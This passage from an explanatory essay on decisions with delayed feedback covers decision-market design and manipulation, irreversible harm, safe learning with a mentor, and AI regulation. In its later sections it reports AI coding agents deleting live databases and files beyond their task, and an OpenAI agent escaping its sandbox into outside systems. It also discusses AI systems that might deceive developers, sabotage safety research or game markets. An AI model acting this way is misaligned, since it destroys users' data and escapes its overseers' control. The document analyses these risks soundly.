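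This shows that a market can produce the bias by itself, but not how often it will. The calculation assumes that approval correlates with good times, rather than deriving that link from how people trade. There is little evidence from real markets. In the mid-2000s, the carmaker Ford ran internal markets on how well new features would do if the company tested them with customers, and traders were too optimistic about features with low and middling prices. They may have reasoned that Ford would test only promising features, but ordinary enthusiasm would produce the same pattern.

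### Deciding at random

If the government in the earlier example decided whether to adopt the policy by flipping a coin, traders would learn nothing about the economy from its adoption. The prices would be 75 with the policy and 80 without it, so they would favour rejecting the harmful policy. Nobody wants to make every decision by coin flip, so Hanson suggests that the organisation instead randomly reject about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise have accepted.

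If these random rejections are pooled with all the others, the price without the policy rises only from 68 to about 69. A reader of Hanson's post asked whether the bets would have to depend on the decision being random, and in this example they would. If traders bet separately on the randomly rejected cases, 80% of which fall in strong years, the price is 92. The price for the accepted cases is 87, so the difference is the policy's true effect, a loss of 5.

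*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a separate problem that arises even when nobody has inside information about the decision. A company will invest in either solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The market puts the chance at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the expert reports both beliefs truthfully, the company chooses wind and voids the bets on solar, so the expert earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If the expert reports 1/3 for solar but claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar. The expert then earns an expected 2/9 of a point for improving the solar forecast, and the company makes the worse investment.

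Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honest forecasts only if every option has some chance of being chosen. The organiser must then divide each payment by that chance. If the company chooses solar 1% of the time, it multiplies payments on the solar forecast by 100, so the expert's correction is worth as much on average as if the company always tested both options. Chen and colleagues compare this to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question in each exam. If any question might be marked, and those less likely to be marked count for more, students have no reason to neglect any.

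The repair makes the expert's payoffs much more variable. Suppose a point is worth $10,000. In a market that always tested solar, the expert would win or lose about $6,700 on the correction. If the market had only a 1% chance of testing solar, the expert would win or lose about $670,000 one time in a hundred, and otherwise nothing. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) cites these swings as a drawback and proposes scoring forecasts against proxies instead of observed outcomes. That avoids the randomness but depends on how good the proxies are, as with any surrogate.

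Leaving out the multiplication makes manipulation cheap. Suppose the organisers decide 1% of cases by coin flip and settle bets only in those, while managers consult the prices in the rest. A contractor seeking a $1 million contract bets to raise the price of its own bid. If managers follow the higher price 80% of the time, the contractor wins the work in about 79% of cases but loses its bets in only 0.5%. It could risk up to $158 million and still break even on average. Multiplying the losses by 200 would stop this, but honest traders would then need 200 times as much money to cover their own bets.

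For large decisions, the randomness is the main obstacle. A website loses little by showing 1% of its visitors a worse page. But if one national policy is $10 billion worse than another, choosing it 1% of the time costs an average of $100 million per decision, and the government would eventually have to carry it out. If traders doubt that the government would do so, they have no reason to forecast the unpopular option carefully.

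Some decisions are already uncertain enough that the decision maker doesn't need to randomize. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) studies a lender who asks people how likely their acquaintances are to repay a loan, then lends to the borrowers with the best prospects. The people reporting can't be sure who will get a loan, so each has a reason to be honest about everyone. This depends on having many similar decisions at once, which a hospital with one timetable doesn't have.

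### Paying an adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid randomness by having a company ask an expert only which option is best and how well it will turn out. The company always follows the recommendation, but it can't simply pay for accuracy. Suppose the best option succeeds 60% of the time and another always fails. Under the scoring rule from the solar example, an honest forecast earns an average of 0.52 for the first option and 1 for the second, so the expert will recommend the option that always fails.

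Their solution is to sell the expert shares in the project at a rising price. Suppose each share will be worth between $0 and $1, and the price starts at zero and rises by a cent with each share sold. An expert who expects the shares to be worth 70 cents buys about 70 of them, for an expected profit of roughly $24.50. Recommending an option whose shares they expect to be worth 40 cents would bring only about $8. The expert therefore recommends the best option, and the number of shares they buy shows what they think it is worth.

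The company learns nothing else this way. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no payment scheme of this kind can also give the expert a strict incentive to reveal how widely the results might vary, or how likely a particular outcome is, without distorting the recommendation. An evaluator worried about a rare disaster would have to include its harm in the measure of success beforehand.

With several experts, no one can be allowed to profit from the project's failure, which rules out *short-selling*, or betting that the shares will fall. Conditional markets normally allow such bets. But someone who bets against a bad proposal wins only if the organisation adopts it, so a trader with a large bet of this kind may prefer not to push the price low enough to stop the proposal.

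### Bets that take ten years to pay

Even an honest market works badly over long periods, because traders could earn interest elsewhere. At 4% a year, 50 cents grows to 74 cents in ten years. A trader should therefore pay 50 cents for a contract worth $1 if a ten-year plan succeeds only if they think its chance of success is above 74%. Someone who bets against the plan also puts up 50 cents, so they must think the chance is below 26%. A price of 50 cents is compatible with any estimate between 26% and 74%. Over one year, the range is only 48% to 52%.

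The problem is worse for long shots. Betting against a contract that trades at 10 cents means putting up 90 cents, which would grow to $1.33 in the bank over the same period, but the bet pays at most $1. Nobody would make that bet even if they were certain to win, so the price stays too high.

Page and Clemen found this pattern in real markets in a 2013 study, *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* Prices were reasonably accurate when a market was close to ending, but for more distant events, unlikely outcomes were priced too high and likely ones too low. A bias that pulls every price towards the middle needn't change the ranking of two plans, but it can hide a real difference between them, since few traders will bother to correct a small gap.

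Hanson's design for futarchy deals with part of this by having people bet with an asset such as a stock index fund, so their stakes keep growing while they wait. Traders can also sell before the contract settles if others come to agree with them. Shareholders do this routinely, which is why a share price can respond within minutes to news about profits ten years away. But a hospital has no share price, and someone holding a contract on how its chronic patients fare may struggle to find a buyer.

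Such markets are likely to be *thin*, meaning that few people trade in them. Hanson points out that the number of conditional markets grows roughly with the square of the number of events, so 100 events allow about 10,000 markets. Most would have no traders. Hanson proposes an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at some price. The organiser covers its losses, which are limited. *Designing Information Markets for Decision Making* (2005) argues that decision-makers would willingly pay such subsidies, and that tying a decision to the price typically increases trading. But the subsidy for a ten-year market has to be large enough to compensate traders for studying the question and then waiting a decade to be paid.

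### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Some questions never get an answer, such as how many patients would have stayed under the timetable that the hospital rejected. *Reciprocal scoring*, which Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed in 2021, pays forecasters for predicting the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters. If the groups can't communicate, a forecaster's best prediction of that median is usually their own careful answer to the question. When the researchers tested this on questions that did resolve, the forecasts were about as accurate as those of people paid for being right.

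*Self-resolving markets*, which Srinivasan, Karger and Chen proposed in 2023, work in a similar way. Traders give forecasts one after another until the market stops at a random point. The market then treats the final forecast as the outcome, and earlier traders earn money for moving the forecast towards it. Suppose a trader moves the forecast from 50% to 65%, and the final forecast is 70%. In a simple version that uses squared error, the error falls from 0.04 to 0.0025, and the trader's reward is proportional to this reduction. Traders who repeat the current forecast earn nothing.

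Both methods can pay within days, even for ten-year plans. Their weakness is that they reward agreement. If nearly everyone wrongly believes that patients don't mind which doctor they see, a receptionist who knows better will lose money unless later traders recognise this. An ordinary market would pay the receptionist, but only after two years.

### Trials so far

Real tests are few and mostly short. After the coin experiment, Manifold's traders used conditional markets to choose their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors against one of the site's users. The opponent fixed each move before trading began and could trade early in each round, which made manipulation easy. The traders won 4–3, but they would have had an even chance of winning if they had chosen their moves at random.

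*An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) suggested testing futarchy in organisations run through a blockchain, since they can try new forms of government quickly. The best-known example is MetaDAO, which has used futarchy since late 2023. It approves a proposal if its token trades sufficiently higher in the market that assumes approval than in the market that assumes rejection. In early 2024 an investor offered to buy new tokens from MetaDAO at a low price, and tried to get the offer approved by bidding up the token's price in the approval market. Other traders sold to the investor, and the proposal failed.

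Optimism, the network that ran the retroactive funding rounds, held a larger experiment in 2025. Volunteers used play money to bet on how much various projects would increase deposits on Optimism's networks if they received a grant, and the prices determined the five winners. The forecasts were far too high, but the market could still have chosen well, because it only had to rank the projects correctly. The outcome was known after about three months, so the experiment provides little evidence about plans whose effects take years.

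### How a proposer can buy approval

MetaDAO's traders defeated one attempt at manipulation, but a better-planned attempt might succeed. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several possible attempts against an organisation that passes a proposal if its token trades at least 2% higher in the market conditional on passing than in the market conditional on failing. Suppose a proposer asks for $1 million for consulting work that nobody needs. The token is worth $1.00 if the proposal fails and $0.98 if it passes. To win, the proposer must hold the price conditional on passing at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents for every token that others sell. If they sell 10 million tokens, this costs $400,000 and the proposer still gains $600,000. If the attempt fails, the trades are void and the proposer gets the money back.

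A proposer can also exploit decision selection bias. Suppose a $600,000 advertising campaign has a 20% chance of including a valuable partnership. The campaign is worth $1.2 million with the partnership and $100,000 without it, so approving it would lose the organisation $280,000 on average. But if the proposer submits the plan before anyone knows whether the partnership will happen, and the news is due while the market is open, traders will expect the plan to pass mainly when the news is good. The market price conditional on approval can then be high enough for the plan to pass.

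A reply to the post casts doubt on whether such attacks matter much in practice. An organisation that approves one pointless payment will probably approve more, so traders would mark its token down by much more than the payment. If they thought the token was worth only $0.90 after approval, propping up the price against sales of 10 million tokens would cost $1.2 million, more than the proposer stood to gain. This argument is plausible for blatant attacks, but traders may not recognise subtle ones.

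Wüthrich, York and Parkes (2023) show that no payment scheme can guarantee honest forecasts when the forecasters care about the decision. An organisation can reduce manipulation only by spending more or by giving the forecasts less influence. An AI system trained to get its proposals approved would also care about the decision, and it might find weaknesses in the market faster than human proposers do.

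The gatekeeper in the post's title is a panel of people who reject vague proposals, one-sided contracts and threats before trading starts. They could abuse this power by blocking rivals and letting their own bad proposals through. But their task is much easier than forecasting, since they can often spot a missing detail or a threat just by reading the proposal.

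## Harms that cannot be undone when the feedback arrives

If the hospital learns after two years that its new timetable drove chronic patients away, it can bring back the old one and perhaps win some of them back, but it can do nothing for a patient who died because no doctor knew them well enough to notice that their heart was failing. An *irreversible harm* is damage that people cannot repair without unacceptable sacrifices, even after feedback arrives. Feedback that arrives after such a harm can improve only later decisions, so the evaluator has to rely on foresight or find some way to learn the truth before acting.

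### The value of finding out first

Suppose an action pays 10 but has a 10% chance of also causing a loss of 80. Acting at once is worth 10 − 0.1 × 80 = 2 on average, so someone who has to decide today should go ahead. But if they can pay 1 to learn whether the harm will occur, they can act only when it won't, and this is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. The comparison changes if someone can repair the harm:

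| Cost of the harm or its repair | Act at once | Pay 1 to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 2 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

When the repair costs 5, the action is worth taking even if the harm is certain. The information can't change the decision, so waiting for it is a mistake.

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) introduced this idea to environmental economics. The owner of a forest can preserve it now and develop the land later, but can't develop the land and then get the forest back. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) expresses the value of keeping the choice open as a difference between two averages. In the example above, deciding after learning the truth yields 9 on average and deciding beforehand yields 2, so no one should pay more than 7 for the information. Fisher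 shows that this value is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

The information doesn't have to be perfect either. A check that reduces the payoff by 1 and catches only half of the dangerous cases, with no false alarms, would still raise the value of the decision from 2 to 4.5. So an evaluator with mediocre foresight can be well worth consulting when the harm is permanent.

Waiting is useful, however, only if the decision-maker learns something from it. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the owner learns what the forest is worth simply because time passes. If the hospital keeps its old timetable for two more years, it learns almost nothing about how patients would react to the new one. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, adds that delay can itself do permanent damage, as when governments wait for better climate science while the planet warms.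 It also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which the value of waiting justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth.

### Learning where some mistakes are permanent

The formulas for delayed rewards in bandit problems assumed a limit on how much a learner could lose in one round. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) write in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes something similar, either that no action has permanent effects or that someone resets the world after each episode. Under either assumption, a learner can try everything and make up for its mistakes later.

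In training, a coding agent that wipes its sandbox usually loses one reward and starts the next attempt from a fresh copy.

Suppose a learner must choose between two doors and can't tell them apart. One leads to a point every week forever, the other leads to nothing, and the learner can't go back. If it picks at random, it loses an average of 260 points over ten years compared with someone who knew the right door. The average loss stays at half a point a week no matter how many weeks pass, whereas in an ordinary bandit problem it shrinks towards zero. Trying a door reveals which one was better, but the learner can no longer use the answer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a formal version with two worlds that are identical except that the actions are swapped, so any policy does badly in at least one of them.

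Theorists call a situation like the bad door a *trap*. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that algorithms guaranteed to have low regret across a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that an agent is also doomed if it has the less ambitious goal of eventually doing as well as is possible from wherever it finds itself. An agent stuck behind the bad door meets this goal, since nothing it does there could earn more.

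### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell let the agent ask a *mentor*, who shows it what they would do in the current situation. The agent tries to maximise its chance of never causing a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. This standard is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

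They first show that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on an ever smaller share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. In the proof, they divide the possible situations into many groups, and what the mentor does in one group reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in every group it hasn't asked about.

The positive result needs more assumptions. The mentor must be available at every step and follow a fixed policy. That policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn from examples when there are no catastrophes. An action that the mentor considers right in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, which Plaut and colleagues call *local generalization*. The agent mostly follows policies that have matched the mentor's answers so far. It occasionally asks for help at random,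 and it always asks when the situation is too different from those in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take.

Under these assumptions, the agent becomes almost as safe as the mentor over a long enough period, and the share of steps on which it asks for help falls towards zero, though it can fall very slowly. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the guaranteed upper limit on that share takes 64 times as many steps if one number describes each situation, and about 4 trillion times as many if ten numbers do. These figures come from worst-case limits, so an agent might do much better in practice. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to agents that must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophes, in a world that nobody resets.

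The theorem helps when an agent's mentor knows what is dangerous, as when a surgeon oversees an AI system that performs surgery. It helps much less with late effects that nobody can foresee, because the agent only becomes as safe as its mentor. Local generalization can also fail in ordinary office work. For example, a live database may look almost identical to a test database to an agent, but a command that is harmless in the test database can be disastrous in the live one.

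### AI agents that deleted the wrong data

In April 2026 the founder of PocketOS, a maker of car-rental software, reported such a disaster. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to their cloud provider, Railway. The service was down for 30 hours. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the agent had found an access token on the user's computer, and that Railway's system had treated the request like any other authorised command. Railway later recovered the data.

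Two similar cases followed. In September, Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files (TechRadar, *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*). Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, reports that the agent had been told to change only a test copy. It apparently mishandled a Windows *junction*, which makes a folder stored in one place appear in another (SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause). On 4 November, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who had asked it to renumber some pages. Cross reports that Baude got the files back only because Dropbox kept old versions where Claude couldn't reach them.

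Not all such reports are reliable. In October, a Swedish reality show lost a whole season and reports blamed an AI agent, but the broadcaster, TV4, denied this (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*).

All of these harms appeared quickly. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and anyone who looked at the database could see the result. But by then the data was gone, and whether the loss was permanent depended on what other people had backed up and where.

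News reports can't show how often agents do this, because nobody reports the jobs in which an agent deleted nothing. Researchers can measure it more easily than most irreversible harms, since a deletion in a sandbox does no harm and they can repeat the test thousands of times. But as with rare disasters in simulated plans, very rare failures may show up only after tens of thousands of runs. The tests also have to include the right hazards, and few testers would have thought to put a junction in the test copy before September.

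### Making more actions reversible

Railway responded by making deletion slower. It already had a feature that waited 48 hours before permanently deleting data, but requests sent directly to its system bypassed the wait. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway closed that gap within days. The delay lets customers reverse a mistaken deletion, but it requires some extra storage and makes customers wait even when they want sensitive data gone immediately. It works only if someone notices the mistake within 48 hours and the retained data is out of the agent's control, as Baude's old versions were and PocketOS's backups were not.

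Another option is to ask a person to confirm any step that can't be undone. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 commands a day, ten of them irreversible. A user who spends ten seconds checking each command loses almost three hours, and will probably start approving them without reading. Checking only the ten takes less than two minutes, but they are hard to identify. An agent that mistakes the live database for a test copy may not request confirmation, so it is safer to build the check into the system that stores the data, which records which database is live.

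*Staged rollout*, in which a plan starts small and expands if nothing goes wrong, is the equivalent of an undo button for plans with slow effects. Suppose the action that gains 10 and might lose 80 is a timetable for 30 clinics, and the hospital tries it in one of them. If that trial shows whether the timetable would cause the loss, the hospital can expect to gain about 8.8 in total, compared with 2 if it changes all the clinics at once. Even the trial clinic produces a small gain on average. The main drawback is delay. If waiting two years for the clinic's results loses half of the benefit in the other 29, the expected gain falls to about 4.4. Three such stages would take six years.

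A small trial can also miss harms that occur only at full scale. Family doctors might ignore a change in one clinic but refer patients elsewhere once the whole hospital adopts it. Some actions cannot be tried on a small scale at all. A gene released into one valley, for example, may spread to the next.

### Does the first critical attempt have to succeed?

Railway could fix its service because both it and its customer survived the failure. In the list that MIRI published, Yudkowsky claims that the first attempt to run an AI system capable of killing everyone has to succeed, because nobody would be left to learn from a mistake. He thinks researchers would find out what works within a hundred years if they had unlimited attempts. He also argues that people can't judge a powerful system's plans by inspecting them.

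Yudkowsky argues that some problems won't appear in weaker systems, though he accepts that people can learn a great deal from those systems first. A system might deceive its developers only once it is capable enough to get away with it, and he guesses that about half of the problems of highly capable systems appear even later than such deception. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early in a laboratory, but they would have to predict those problems, reproduce them faithfully, and find solutions that still work in the stronger system.

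Optimists reply that many smaller failures will come first, and people will learn from them as engineers learn from a collapsed bridge. They expect each AI system to be only slightly more capable than the last, so developers can use a trusted older system to help supervise the new one. On this view, no single system will suddenly be able to take over, and safety does not depend on getting any single attempt right.

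Gradual progress makes a sudden takeover less likely, but some failures may still go unnoticed. A misaligned system might sabotage safety research, or train its successor to share its goals, without doing anything that looks like a failure. Developers would then trust the successor more than they should and use it to supervise the next system.

The risk of disaster depends heavily on whether one unsolved problem is enough to cause it. Suppose there are 20 independent problems, and developers have a 95% chance of solving each in time. If leaving any one unsolved would be fatal, the chance of survival is 36%. But if a disaster requires three independent safeguards to fail together, and each fails 10% of the time, the risk is one in a thousand. Yudkowsky's argument resembles the first calculation, and the optimists' resembles the second. Both calculations assume independence, which is not a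 safe assumption, especially for safeguards that all rely on similar AI systems.

The record so far supports one of the optimists' points, that serious but survivable failures happen. During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI came forward and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. By 27 July, Hugging Face had published a technical timeline that other companies could study.

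It is less clear that people learn enough from such failures. Railway changed its system within days of the PocketOS deletion, but the change did not protect files on other people's computers in September and November. Lessons about a familiar kind of accident spread slowly, even though the victims could describe exactly what had happened.

Yudkowsky agrees that more time to learn would help before a dangerous attempt that might be unsurvivable, but he doubts that waiting will remain possible. He expects several other organisations to be able to build a dangerous system within about two years of the first. A cautious developer would then accept the disadvantages of waiting while a rival took the risk anyway. Waiting works only if all of them have to wait, and imposing that is mostly a job for governments.

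### Approval beforehand or liability afterwards

A government can require approval before a company uses a risky product, or let the company decide and make it pay for any harm. The classic comparison of the two is economist Steven Shavell's 1984 paper *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do, and it costs little to administer because courts act only when something goes wrong. But it is a weak deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company can pay, or when the company is unlikely to be sued.

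Suppose a company would earn $1 billion from an AI system that has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, so the company should not release it. But if the company has only $50 billion to lose, its expected payment is $0.5 billion, and release looks profitable. Delay weakens liability further, because lawsuits can take years, as those over social media did, and slow harms are hard to trace to one product. Liability works better for harms like the deleted files, where the victim knows within minutes what happened and the company can afford to pay.

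Approval stops a harmful action before it starts, but the regulator then has the evaluator's usual problem of predicting consequences. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in the US Congress that divide the work differently. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Before the harm | After the harm |
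|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval to release an advanced model; independent organisations do the testing | No liability rule described |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies test models before internal or external use | Developers are liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations test models, with no binding federal safety standards | No liability rule described |

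In OpenAI's July incident, the agent broke into other companies' systems during a test, before any release, so a rule that required approval only for releases would have come too late. The SAFE AI Act would require tests before a company uses a model internally, although those tests would still need a secure sandbox. The Act's liability rule would seem to cover Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test, but it might not cover PocketOS, which was itself using the agent.

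Approval also requires enough staff to review the models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a similar framework, warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. It identifies liability for severe harms as the hardest part to define, because the framework states it as a single principle without specifying how a court would apply it.

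The SAFE AI Act would let the regulator directly limit how fast a company's models may gain capabilities. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three proposals, but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If the trend METR measured continues, AI systems will be able to complete tasks about 32 times as long by then. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a system almost immediately, but only after recognising that there is an emergency.
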